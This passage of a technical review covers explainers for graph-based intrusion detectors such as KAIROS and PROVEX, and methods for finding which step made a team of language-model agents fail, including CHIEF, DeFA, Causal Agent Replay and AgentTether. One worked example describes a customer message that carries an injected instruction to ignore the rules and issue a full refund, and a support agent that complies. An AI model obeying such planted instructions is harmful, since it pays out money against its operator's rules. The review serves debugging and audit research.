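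A more basic problem is that VA-TGExplainer looks for the mask that minimises the error, −log p, for the event's true label. If the label is the observed type, as it is in PROVEX's settings for GNNExplainer, this error is also KAIROS's measure of surprise. Suppose the model gives "execute" a probability of 0.005 on the full history, an error of 5.3. Keeping only past event A gives 0.004, an error of 5.5, and keeping only past event B gives 0.4, an error of 0.9. GraphMask would choose A because it preserves the surprise, whereas an explainer that minimises the error would choose B, which makes the alarm look unnecessary.

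Some surprising events also can't be explained by past events. If a web server starts a command shell for the first time, this is alarming because the server has never done it before, and no selection of past events can show that.

### The attack of 6 April 2018

Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on one attack from another DARPA dataset, CADETS. The attack lasted from 11:00 to 12:15 on 6 April 2018, or five windows. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 had an error above 5.016, meaning the model gave the observed event type a probability below 0.7%. Cheng and colleagues count only 1,248 attack events in the whole dataset, so at least 88% of these high-error events were not part of the attack, and an analyst needs some way to rank them.

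For the first window, PROVEX ranked three interactions highest: the nginx web server started a bash shell, the shell accessed the file /tmp/lib.so, and the shell contacted an outside address. Dhanuka and Rastogi label these execution, persistence and exfiltration. An edge mask can't produce such labels, so they must come from someone's knowledge of attacks.

They then removed each of the three interactions from the graph and reran the detector, and did the same with two interactions with low weights.

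| Interaction removed | GraphMask weight | Change in anomaly score | Alarm remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx → bash | 0.85 | −78% | no |
| bash → /tmp/lib.so | 0.79 | −52% | no |
| bash → outside address | 0.72 | −41% | no |
| sshd → log | 0.12 | −3% | yes |
| cron → tmp | 0.08 | −1% | yes |

This test is the best evidence in *PROVEX* because it tests the alarm directly. Each of the top three interactions was necessary for the alarm, given the rest of the log. The three falls add up to 171%, so the interactions don't contribute independently, which is plausible in a chain where one event changes how the model processes the next. Removing nginx → bash removes the surprise of that event and also changes the context of everything bash did later, and the test doesn't separate these effects. It also included only five removals.

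The fidelity figures are harder to use because *PROVEX* describes sufficiency in two conflicting ways. For GNNExplainer, it reports a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. It defines comprehensiveness as the fall in the model's probability when the explanation is removed, and sufficiency as the fall when only the explanation is kept. Both scores are good by these definitions. But the methods section describes sufficiency as how strongly the explanation alone still signals an anomaly, and gives 0.8 as an example of a good score. By that description, 0.15 would be poor.

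The comprehensiveness score is also a problem. The probability of the observed type was below 0.007 for every event above the threshold, so it can't fall by 0.82. The average might come from ordinary events, to which the model gives a high probability, or "probability" might mean something else here. An earlier passage of *PROVEX* describes comprehensiveness as a relative fall in the anomaly score, and a relative fall of 0.82 would be possible.

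GraphMask took one to two seconds per event, GNNExplainer two to three, and VA-TGExplainer three to five. Running all three on 25 events would take about three or four minutes per window, or 12 to 21 minutes for the five windows one after another. That may be acceptable for an investigation but is slow for a team with thousands of alerts to sort. One explanation took about 30 seconds because it had to run without a graphics processor.

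No professional analyst tested PROVEX in a formal study. Dhanuka and Rastogi judge the explanations helpful based on feedback from peers and their own reading of this one attack. They did not compare the explainers with randomly chosen events, or measure whether VA-TGExplainer is more stable than the others, though they built it for that purpose. They also say that the final report omits the uncertainty of each weight, although a sample report in the appendix includes a variance. An analyst who received only the average weight couldn't tell how certain the explanation was.

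Node memory is also a problem for PROVEX. Its explainers work from stored copies of each event's neighbourhood and of the node memories, so masking a past event presumably does not remove its effect on those memories.

### Trace2Vec and the evidence that an explanation leaves out

*Detecting Complex Multi-Step Attacks with Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, Trace2Vec, which adapted T-GNNExplainer's tree search to attack detection. Its two parts, the sniffer and the excavator, correspond to T-GNNExplainer's navigator and explorer, but search for the events behind a detected attack.

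The researchers tested Trace2Vec partly on CERT, a simulated record of activity on office computers. The sample had 1.3 million events, 470 of them malicious. In one case, an employee logs into a colleague's computer, copies sensitive files and sends them to a private email address. To make the case harder, the researchers added months of ordinary browsing and email between the suspicious events. Trace2Vec connected an event near the end of the employee's second visit to the file access during the first. T-GNNExplainer missed the first visit, which the researchers attribute to its limit on the number of neighbours. This example illustrates how a short candidate list can lose old evidence, but it is a single case made for the purpose.

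Trace2Vec's best fidelity on CERT was 1.94, compared with 1.62 for T-GNNExplainer. This fidelity measure is signed, so an explainer scores higher by leaving out events that counted against an attack. That may be harmless when an analyst only wants to know where to look. If the explanation is used to accuse an employee, the missing events could be the ordinary work that made the same login look innocent.

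### Keeping the detector's score exactly

Two papers from August 2026, both by Nekka, Seba and colleagues, explain anomaly detectors that work on graph snapshots. Both use the UCI messages between students rather than audit logs, with artificial links added as anomalies. They are relevant here because they give a guarantee about the detector's score.

Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, present X-StrGNN. Its detector, StrGNN, examines the surroundings of a link in each of the last five snapshots, then combines the five results in order. X-StrGNN multiplies every message between nodes by a weight m and every snapshot's result by a weight g. Setting a weight to 0 removes that piece of evidence. With all weights at 1, the guarantee is

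f(G | m = 1, g = 1) = f(G)

for every input G. The proof is short, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing and the detector's trained parameters stay fixed.

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation* attributes the exactness to another design choice: the detector divides by the number of neighbours in the original graph, not the masked one. But the two numbers are the same when all weights are 1, so the choice matters only when a weight is below 1. Suppose a node averages its own value of 1 with its neighbours' values of 2 and 3, which gives 2. Masking the 3 gives (1 + 2)/3 = 1 if the divisor stays fixed and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 if it doesn't. In the second case, removing one neighbour also increases the influence of the others.

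The numerical check agrees with the proof. The detector's accuracy was the same to ten decimal places, and no individual score changed by more than about 0.0000001, which is rounding error.

An explanation used as evidence should be about the decision that was actually made. Suppose a bank blocks a payment with a score of 0.93 and the customer objects. If attaching the explainer changed the score to 0.88, the bank would be explaining a score it never acted on. T-GNNExplainer and PROVEX also leave the trained detector unchanged, but they have to run it on altered inputs, and the code for doing so may not reproduce the original score even when nothing has been removed. Qu and colleagues suspected such a discrepancy in T-GNNExplainer's code. Anyone who wants to file an explanation as evidence should check that the unmasked run returns the recorded score, which takes little work.

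The guarantee does not show that the explanation is right, since an explainer that assigned weights at random would also satisfy it. In the experiments, removing all the evidence lowered the detector's confidence. Keeping only the 20% that X-StrGNN ranked highest still led to 74% of that drop, compared with 82% for a random 20%. X-StrGNN was better at finding the most important snapshot. Removing the snapshot it chose had 1.6 times the effect of removing a random one, though a simple gradient method reached 1.8. X-StrGNN's advantages were its speed, at 0.66 milliseconds per link, and rankings that hardly changed when the input changed slightly.

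The promise also applies only to the corrected version of the detector. The researchers found five defects in StrGNN's published code and fixed them before their experiments. One of them scrambled the time axis, so that the third step of the calculation didn't correspond to the third snapshot. The corrected detector would give different scores from the original code, so an explanation of it wouldn't cover past alarms from the original.

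Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution*, make the same promise for X-AddGraph, which explains the detector AddGraph. X-AddGraph identifies the most influential nodes, recent snapshot and older snapshot. The older snapshots it picked had a larger effect on the score than random ones (0.127 compared with 0.074).

Its node explanations are less informative because snapshots in this dataset are so sparse that the top five nodes often include the whole neighbourhood. For the detector's most confident correct alarms, the explanations left nothing out, so they unsurprisingly reproduced the score. In one example, the explanation for an alarm about a link between nodes 17 and 1199 consists of those two nodes.

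### What silencing an alarm says about the attack

PROVX, the system in *Cutting the Fuse*, is separate from PROVEX despite the similar name. It searches for the smallest set of interactions whose removal silences a detector's alarm. In one example, a malicious browser extension accesses a shell and launches a program that contacts the attacker's server. Of the removals shown, only removing both of the extension's actions silences the alarm. On average, PROVX's suggested removals silenced about 46% of alarms.

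Wu and colleagues hope that analysts will use these interactions to decide what to block. They caution that even if editing the log stops the alarm, blocking the same interactions might not stop the attack, and that people should review the list before anyone acts on it. An attacker prevented from launching one program might launch another, and analysts can't learn whether that would happen from the detector's response to an edited log.

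Events can also be important to an attack but have little effect on the detector's output. KAIROS's summary of the Firefox attack left out the browser's connections to two malicious addresses, although the attacker got in through the browser. Browsers contact outside addresses all the time, so these events had small errors. An explainer that starts from the events with the largest errors, as PROVEX does, would probably miss them too.

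KAIROS can also flag harmless activity. In another DARPA dataset, nginx went back to serving ordinary requests after the attacker had used it, but KAIROS kept flagging it because its memory still contained traces of the attack. Cheng and colleagues argue that any compromised process deserves suspicion, which is reasonable, but those later requests were not steps in the attack. PROVEX also explains false alarms that KAIROS raises over rare maintenance work. Dhanuka and Rastogi saw this in a window after the attack, and point out that the explanation may at least help an analyst recognise the mistake.

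A ranking like PROVEX's can therefore help an analyst decide which log entries to read first, and the removal test suggests that it can pick out the entries an alarm depends on. *PROVEX* also describes the selected events as causal. Some of them are, but the evidence for that comes from the log. The operating system recorded that nginx started bash, so that shell would not have existed without the event. The weight of 0.85 shows only that the event influenced KAIROS's prediction. An analyst still has to examine what made nginx start the shell, and what the shell did next, to find out whether the event let the attacker in.

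## Finding the step that made a team of language-model agents fail

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, and sees the result before choosing the next. Developers often combine agents into a team, in which one may plan the work, another browse the web and a third do calculations. When the team gives a wrong answer, someone has to read the log to find out where it went wrong. This can be hard. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that a single false claim or wrong tool call can spread through later rounds of conversation and cause further errors that obscure the first.

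### An agent run as a temporal graph

To turn a run into a temporal graph, we can make the agents, tools and documents the nodes, and each message, tool call and document access an event. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a run in which a team had to count the films that two rankings have in common. Three steps matter:

| Step | What happened | Possible events |
|---|---|---|
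| 12 | WebSurfer retrieves one of the rankings | WebSurfer reads a web page; WebSurfer messages Assistant |
| 16 | Assistant compares the two rankings | Assistant messages the other agents |
| 19 | The team answers "five" | an agent messages the user |

The correct answer was six. The ranking from step 12 has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but Assistant put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*.

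A TGNN could process such a stream if the text of each message were encoded as the event's feature vector. GUARDIAN (Zhou et al., 2025) also models the collaboration between agents as a temporal graph, to detect errors. But most of the methods below use a different graph, in which each step is a node and a link means a later step used something from an earlier one.

Logs seldom record these links. The film log shows that step 16 came after step 12, but not that Assistant used the ranking from step 12. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) therefore separates execution links, which record who acted and in what order, from dependency links, which record what each step relied on. For example, if a booking agent reads a price and holds a reservation, but the price changes before the agent confirms, the confirmation is a mistake even though every step happened in the right order. Only the dependency link from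 the confirmation to the old price shows what went wrong.

Zhao grades each dependency link by the evidence for it. A link is "observed" if the log shows both steps using the same file or database row, "declared" if developers added logging for reads and writes, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption. Even an observed link doesn't prove that one step relied on the other.

The weakest assumption is that every step relied on all the steps before it. A run with n steps then has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 45 for ten steps, whatever the agents did. These links follow from the order of execution, so they add no information to it. This is a problem for Who&When, the benchmark that contains the film run, because its logs don't record reads and writes. More informative links have to come from interpreting the text, which the methods below leave to a language model.

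### The earliest decisive error

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, give a formal definition of the task. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have resulted if the agent at step t had acted correctly. The decisive error to be found is at step

t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The step t* is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Only one agent acts at each step, so t* also determines which agent was responsible.

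In the film run, correcting step 16 would have led to the answer "six". Correcting step 19 would have worked too, because an agent could still have noticed the mistake and answered "six". Replacing the final answer with the right one would fix almost any run that ends in an answer, which is why the definition specifies the earliest such step.

The definition must also limit what counts as a correction. If any improvement counted, the first step would always be decisive, because an agent could have given the right answer there. Deng and colleagues avoid this by considering only steps that contain an error and asking whether the agent could feasibly have done better at that point. Step 12 retrieved the right ranking, so it contains no error.

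Some runs have no decisive error. Suppose the answer is a sum, and two agents each contribute a wrong figure. Correcting either figure alone leaves the sum wrong, so no step satisfies the definition. Similarly, in the four-event example, removing either of the redundant events a and b alone left the prediction unchanged.

The formula also treats the outcome of a corrected run as certain. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same correction might lead to success in seven replays out of ten, and the definition includes no threshold for how many must succeed.

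### What Who&When contains

Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025, with 184 logs of failed runs on general research questions. Of these, 126 come from teams assembled by a program, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people. The program-assembled teams' runs average about nine steps, while the longest runs in the benchmark have up to 130. Human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, reaching a consensus over several rounds. The labels are therefore expert judgements about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

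The benchmark came with three simple ways to prompt a language model, which reads the whole log at once, judges it step by step, or repeatedly decides which half contains the error. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, where the model doesn't know the correct answer to the team's task, these prompts find the exact step in 16% to 18% of the automatic teams' logs and 5% to 7% of Magentic-One's. Choosing a step at random scores 19% on the automatic teams' logs in the same table, or 12% by Zhao's calculation. So on these shorter logs, the prompts did at best a little better than guessing.

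### Graphs drawn by a language model

CHIEF, which Wang and colleagues presented in February 2026, has a language model turn the log into a graph before looking for the error. The model divides the run into subtasks, guided by worked solutions to similar tasks. Within each subtask, it summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links subtasks, agents and steps. For subtasks and agents, it notes how a mistake at one end of a link could have caused a problem at the other, and for steps it records the data passed between them.

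Next, the model writes a checklist for each subtask that lists the subtask's goal, preconditions, evidence to verify and success criteria. CHIEF goes through the subtasks from last to first. If a subtask fails its checklist, CHIEF examines the agents in it, and then the individual steps of any agent that looks suspicious.

In its last stage, CHIEF identifies which suspicious step caused the failure. If a step produced a bad result from valid inputs, the error started there. If its inputs were already bad, CHIEF traces the data back to the step that corrupted them. When a team keeps repeating itself, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planning agent if it kept giving the same instruction, or to the agent carrying out the work if the planner tried new approaches that kept failing. It also excludes errors that the team later corrected. In the film run, this procedure should trace the wrong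 count back to step 16 and stop there, because the ranking from step 12 was correct.

Wang and colleagues call CHIEF's last stage counterfactual attribution, but the language model infers what would have happened from the text, without rerunning anything. They acknowledge that a hallucinated link can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Given the correct answer to the task, CHIEF found the exact step in 52.0% of the automatic teams' logs and 29.3% of Magentic-One's. On Magentic-One's logs, the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered the accuracy of naming the responsible agent from 50.0% to 37.9%. Agent accuracy reached 77.6% only with both the checklists and the final stage. FAMAS, a method that replays each run many times, found more of Magentic-One's decisive steps (41.4%) but used about eight times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

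*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) gives the language model more freedom in drawing the graph. The model decides which steps to combine into a node and adds a link where a later node took over something faulty from an earlier one. A critic checks the graph against the log for up to three rounds. A separate reader then starts from a suspicious node and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the later node's output in the original log contains the error described on the link.

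The table shows how often each approach found the exact step without knowing the correct answer, using two different language models.

| Approach | Automatic teams, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Automatic teams, Claude Opus 5 | Magentic-One, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Magentic-One, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log in one prompt | 19.8% | 46.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Log grouped by agent | 45.2% | 48.8% | – | – |
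| CHIEF | 45.6% | 45.2% | 29.3% | 19.0% |
| Adaptive influence graph | 53.2% | 55.2% | 24.1% | 29.3% |

With DeepSeek, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised the score from 19.8% to 45.2%, almost exactly CHIEF's score, although it added no information. With the stronger Claude Opus 5, CHIEF did slightly worse than a single prompt containing the original log. The adaptive graph did better than both, with 69 of 125 logs correct compared with 58 for the single prompt. The best earlier method had 65 of 126 correct, so the new record is higher by only about four logs.

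The large effect of grouping, and some of the improvement credited to graphs, may come from helping the model count steps. When Deng and colleagues gave the language model GLM-5.2 the whole log in one prompt, it named the exact step in 17.9% of all Who&When runs, but came within one step in 46.7%. A model that often miscounts steps, for instance by starting from one instead of zero, would produce this pattern. DeFA, Deng and colleagues' own method, named the exact step in 52.7% of runs and came within one step in 57.1%. Its lead over the simple prompt therefore shrinks from 35 percentage points to 10 if an error of one step is allowed, and to 3 if an error of three steps is allowed.

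### Whether the links themselves help

DeFA, from October 2026, provides better evidence that links between steps matter. A language model works out the team's conventions, such as which result belongs to which tool request, and a simple program uses them to link steps. The model then adds links where a step used earlier content. In long runs, the model reads one segment in full at a time, with summaries of the others.

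DeFA uses these links to list suspicious steps and to trace where each error came from and how later steps handled it. It then compares the suspicious steps and picks the one whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. In the film example, the links run from step 12 to 16 to 19. By following them, the model compares the ranking with Assistant's interpretation of it and therefore chooses step 16, which matches the experts' label.

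In one experiment, Deng and colleagues kept every candidate step but withheld the links that trace the errors, and the written explanations of those links, from the final comparison. Step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs either way, so the links and explanations together must have helped the model choose between candidates. Because both were removed, the experiment doesn't show how much the structure of the graph contributed by itself.

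DeFA's 52.7% covers both parts of the benchmark. The adaptive graph, run with Claude Opus 5, gets about 47% when its results are pooled in the same way, though the two methods used different language models. Long runs remain difficult, and DeFA found the decisive step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. That is still better than the original Who&When results, which fell from about 15% for logs of ten steps to nearly zero for logs approaching 100 steps, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *DCFA*.

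Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses are useful by giving them to Trace2Skill, a system that writes reusable instructions for agents based on past runs. In four settings with 100 spreadsheet tasks each, agents solved 6 to 15 more tasks with them than with Trace2Skill's own failure analysis. This result doesn't depend on the experts' labels, but a good description of the failure might have helped even where DeFA named the wrong step.

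DCFA, published in September 2026, has a stricter rule for linking steps. It links two steps only if a language model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. These conditions are close to the tests for counterfactual and factual explanations, and redundancy causes the same problem. If two agents independently supply the same wrong figure, neither is necessary for the mistake that follows, so the rule would link neither of them to it.

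DCFA also covers runs that no single correction would fix, because it defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works for a sum of two wrong figures if one is further off than the other, but it doesn't help when the outcome can only be right or wrong. DCFA improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods, but it needs the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have.

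### Small trained graph networks

Li, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, ask whether attribution needs a large language model. Their AFANet is a graph neural network with about 65,000 trainable parameters. Each turn in the conversation is a node, linked to the turns before and after it and to other turns by the same agent. A turn's features include an embedding of its text and measures of how much it differs from the previous turn, from the agent's other turns and from the conversation as a whole. After two rounds of passing information along the links, AFANet combines each agent's turns and predicts whether the agent was at fault and what type of error it made, but it doesn't identify the step that caused the failure.

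AFANet trained on AEGIS-Bench in 1.1 hours and processed the benchmark's whole test set in about a second. A language model with seven billion parameters took 199 seconds on the same test set. AFANet's accuracy at naming faulty agents was measured by micro-F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of faulty agents found. It scored 74.2 on AEGIS-Bench, close to the best fine-tuned language model's 76.5. On Who&When, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 37.9, below all but two of the language models in the comparison.

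The links helped only somewhat. Removing them lowered the agent score from 74.2 to 71.3 on AEGIS-Bench and from 37.9 to 32.2 on Who&When, but raised the AEGIS-Bench score for naming both the agent and the type of error from 17.4 to 18.5.

GRADE (Zhao, June 2026) gives further reason for caution about graph networks, though its main task is to predict whether a run will fail. Zhao used six collections of coding, database and web runs whose logs record the resources each step used. The simplest model uses the number of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then added four summaries of the dependency links, such as their density and the length of the longest chain.

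The measure is the ROC-AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding the summaries improved it in three of the six collections. In SWE-Gym, a collection of coding runs, it rose from 0.663 to 0.804. But when Zhao rewired the links at random, keeping only the number of earlier steps that each step relied on, the score was 0.811. The real links didn't clearly beat the rewired ones in any of the six collections. The test has limited power, because this rewiring can't change two of the four summaries.

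Three standard graph networks did about as well as the eight simple numbers when Zhao trained and tested them on the same collection, averaging 0.70 to 0.71 compared with 0.72. They did worse on collections they hadn't trained on. The simple numbers averaged 0.639 there and never fell below 0.553, while two of the networks fell to 0.337 and 0.234 on their worst collections. Zhao didn't tune the networks, and none of them is a TGNN, so a better design might do better.

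In a smaller experiment on the automatic teams' logs in Who&When, Zhao ranked steps by how likely they were to be the decisive error. A model using eight features of the execution order put the labelled step in its top three in 61% of runs, compared with 52% for a model using only the step's position. Position is a strong clue because 57% of the labelled errors are in the first third of the run. Any method for finding causes in these logs should at least beat the position-only model.

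### Why explaining a predicted failure is a different task

A TGNN explainer shows why a model made its prediction about a run, whereas failure attribution means finding the step that made the run fail. The two give the same answer only if the model relies on the true cause.

Suppose a TGNN has learned that runs with many web searches tend to fail, and gives a run the logit

f = −2 + 0.5 · (number of searches)

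where a value above zero means "will fail". If the film run had eight searches, the logit would be 2. Removing five of them lowers it to −0.5 and flips the prediction, so any five searches form a correct counterfactual explanation. Removing Assistant's message at step 16 changes nothing. The explanation is right about the model, but with five fewer searches Assistant could still have misread the ranking. This kind of model is realistic, since Zhao's four counts alone predicted failure better than chance in all six collections.

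An explainer may miss the decisive step even when the model identifies the true cause, because explainers remove events whereas attribution corrects them. Removing step 16 from the film run leaves no comparison of the rankings, whereas correcting it would leave an accurate one. Errors of omission are harder still, because if an agent should have checked a figure and didn't, the log contains no event to remove.

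None of the attribution methods above uses a TGNN explainer, and there seems to be no published system that runs T-GNNExplainer, CoDy or a similar method on agent logs and then rolls back a run based on the result. A first test could leave out the rollback, but Who&When alone wouldn't be enough for it. All 184 of its runs failed, so a model can't learn from them what distinguishes failure from success. The test would also need logs of what each step read and wrote. According to Zhao, no benchmark yet combines logged dependencies with labels for the faulty step, though CodeTraceBench, a set of coding runs, may come close enough.

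With such data, one could add a final event for the run's outcome and train a TGNN to predict whether that outcome will be failure. The TGNN should beat a model given only the run's length, including on types of task absent from the training data. Otherwise, an explanation is likely to be about length. The explainer would then choose a few events, and researchers would measure how well these account for the prediction and how often they include the labelled step. If the events account for the prediction but miss the step, the TGNN probably relies on something other than the cause. If they don't account for the prediction, the explainer has failed.

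Researchers should also compare the explainer with a ranking by position and with a language model that reads the log. On Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators inject errors into runs, GLM-5.2 with a single prompt found the exact step in 69.7% of a sample of 300 text runs, and DeFA found it in 80.3%. Injected errors would also suit a test of TGNN explainers, because researchers know where the errors are. They would still need to check that each error caused the failure, since a team can recover from a mistake.

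## From an explanation to an audit record and a rollback

A language model can't determine from a log alone what would have happened if one step had gone differently. Shah (2026) tests this in *Causal Agent Replay* by rerunning the agent from that step and counting how often the failure recurs.

### Running an agent again from one step

Causal Agent Replay (CAR) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on earlier ones. At step k, the agent's state sₖ contains its instructions, tools and all messages so far. The language model samples an action aₖ from the probabilities it assigns in that state, and a tool returns a result oₖ. At the end of the run, a function supplied by the user scores the outcome between 0 and 1.

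In such a model, one can change a single variable and recompute everything after it. CAR can sample an action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history, or switch to another language model from that step on. To find the responsible step without having to know the right action, CAR uses only the first of these, called do_resample. It keeps the actions before step k, lets the same language model choose again at step k, and finishes the run. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result.

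In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose that if the agent made the decision again, it would choose a refund 30% of the time, and that it always carries out its decision.

| Step drawn again | Runs that end in a refund | Change from the original run |
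|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. Decide to refund | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision only because a run restarted at step 1 also makes the decision again. Any step before the real cause can look important for this reason. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In the table, this is step 2.

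The step that CAR names can depend on the number of replays. In the film run, Assistant misread a ranking at step 16, and an agent could still have noticed the mistake when it gave the final answer at step 19. Suppose this happens in one replay out of ten. With ten replays and one rescue, a bootstrap interval for the effect of step 19 includes zero, so CAR would probably name step 16. With a hundred replays and ten rescues, the interval excludes zero and CAR names step 19. CAR finds the last step at which a new choice could still have saved the run, whereas the decisive error is defined as the earliest such step. Someone deciding where to add a check may prefer CAR's answer, even though the mistake was made at an earlier step.

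### Two steps that fail together

Testing one step at a time doesn't divide responsibility correctly when a failure requires two mistakes. Shah built a synthetic three-step run that fails only if two of its steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each of these steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when CAR redraws it. Restarting at the first redraws both, so the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Restarting at the second keeps the first mistake, so the probability falls only to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the total of 0.91 to be divided. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step.

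For such cases, CAR estimates each step's Shapley value from the probability of failure when some steps keep their original actions and CAR redraws the others. Keeping the first mistake raises this probability by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if CAR redraws the second, and by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if CAR keeps the second. The average, 0.455, is the first mistake's Shapley value, and the second mistake has the same value. CAR's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and nearly zero for the harmless step.

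Shah also reports that the values sum to 0.909, close to the exact 0.91. This sum is a weaker check than the match between the individual shares, because the contributions along any one order always add up to v(all steps) − v(no steps), however the credit is divided.

In another synthetic run, where only the middle step mattered, the single-step test found that step. These tests are useful because the correct answers are known, but both runs are very simple, and Shah doesn't measure CAR's accuracy on real failures. He compares it with language-model judges by citing their best accuracy on Who&When as about 14%. That figure was out of date, because CHIEF had done much better four months earlier.

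Replaying a real agent is also harder. Hosted language models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. CAR therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. Shah used mock tools and left tools with side effects out of scope. With a live payment system, every replay that ended in a refund would pay the customer again.

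### Deleting an event and preventing it

TGNN explainers delete events from a finished record, and this can give a different answer from a replay. In the four-event example, where either a or b is enough for a "yes", a could be a false document and b a message that repeats its claim.

| Change | Events that remain | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, b, c, d | 2.0 | yes |
| delete a from the log | b, c, d | 2.0 | yes |
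| run again without a | c, d | −1.0 | no |
| delete b from the log | a, c, d | 2.0 | yes |
| run again without b | a, c, d | 2.0 | yes |

Deleting a document from the log leaves the message that quotes it, so the prediction stays the same. If the document had never existed, nobody would have repeated its claim, and the prediction would have changed. Masking a log shows what the model would output from an edited record, but the run has to be replayed to show what the record would have contained without the document.

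The replay in the table is simple because c and d happen as before and nothing replaces a. A real agent that doesn't find the false document might search again and find another copy. The result of a replay is therefore a distribution over outcomes. For example, eight runs in ten might end with a logit of −1.0 and two with 2.0.

*CausalFlow* (2026), which searches for small repairs to failed agent runs, follows the same principle. After replacing one step, it reruns every later step, because any of them may have used the changed result. Even a TGNN explainer that correctly removes an event's traces from the node memory only updates the model's memory of the later events. It still assumes that those events took place.

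Masking is the right test for questions about a detector. KAIROS raised its alarm from a particular log, and deleting the nginx → bash event from that log shows whether the alarm depended on that event. Nobody can replay the attack of 6 April 2018 with a different first step, either. Replay is the right test for the cause of an agent's failure, if someone can restore the agent's starting conditions and tools.

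### From a packet of evidence to a second attempt

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis helps the agent succeed next time. It divides a failed run into units, each containing what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the result. It then links units that are consecutive or that share something, such as a retrieved record or an error message.

Two detectors then look for unusual units. One is a graph neural network trained on 21,143 successful runs of other tasks to model normal execution. The other looks for outliers within the failed run. From each suspicious region, AgentTether keeps the highest-scoring unit, the reasons for its score and a few linked units for context, and drops the routine steps. A language model takes this packet as input and outputs a root cause and a turning point. AgentTether then turns the diagnosis into short instructions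 for the next attempt.

The packet resembles a TGNN explanation in that a graph model helped pick a few events out of a long history. But AgentTether picks events because they are unusual, and doesn't check whether the outcome depended on them.

Giving the agent a diagnosis once isn't enough. Nearly all agents followed the instructions at first, but 29% had violated one by the fifth tool call and half by the thirteenth. AgentTether can therefore monitor the new attempt and insert reminders when the agent stops following its instructions.

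Zhao and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The language model Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks at first, 83 of them in banking. Each method then had up to three more attempts.

| Method | Tasks repaired (of 123) | Banking tasks repaired (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the outcome only | 48 | 17 |
| Retry without any diagnosis | 53 | 22 |
| The agent's own reflection | 55 | 22 |
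| AgentTether, instructions only | 74 | 39 |
| AgentTether, with reminders | 85 | 49 |

With GPT-5.4, AgentTether repaired 56 of 86 failed banking tasks. The reminders don't always help. In banking with Qwen, 13 tasks succeeded only with reminders and three succeeded only without them. Those three received an average of 29 interventions each, compared with 11 for the other 13. Zhao and colleagues think repeated warnings about a necessary action can make an agent change its plan when it should go ahead.

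Fifty-three tasks succeeded on a retry with no diagnosis, so a successful retry doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. Zhao and colleagues also measured the diagnosis directly on 78 banking failures. In 56 of them, the suspicious regions contained the earliest point at which the agent violated a required action. The most suspicious unit was a median of 5.5 units from that point, hardly better than 6.0 for a simple recency rule. They consider the measure strict because the agent may have gone wrong before the first visible violation.

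The graph model still seems to matter a great deal. Without it, AgentTether repaired only about 57 tasks, close to the number a plain retry repaired. The evidence the model selects can help complete the task, but an error of five or six units is too large for identifying which step, or which agent in a team, was responsible.

AgentTether also restarts the task without reversing anything the failed attempt did. That is enough in a simulation, but in a real bank, transfers from that attempt would still be in the accounts.

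### What a rollback has to undo

A rollback may have to deal with events that happened after the prediction under investigation, which even a perfect minimal explanation of that prediction can't include. Suppose message b led an agent to pay an invoice (event e) and to save the false claim in its long-term memory (event g), both after the prediction. The rollback has to deal with a, b, e and g, but even the longer, counterfactual explanation contains only a and b.

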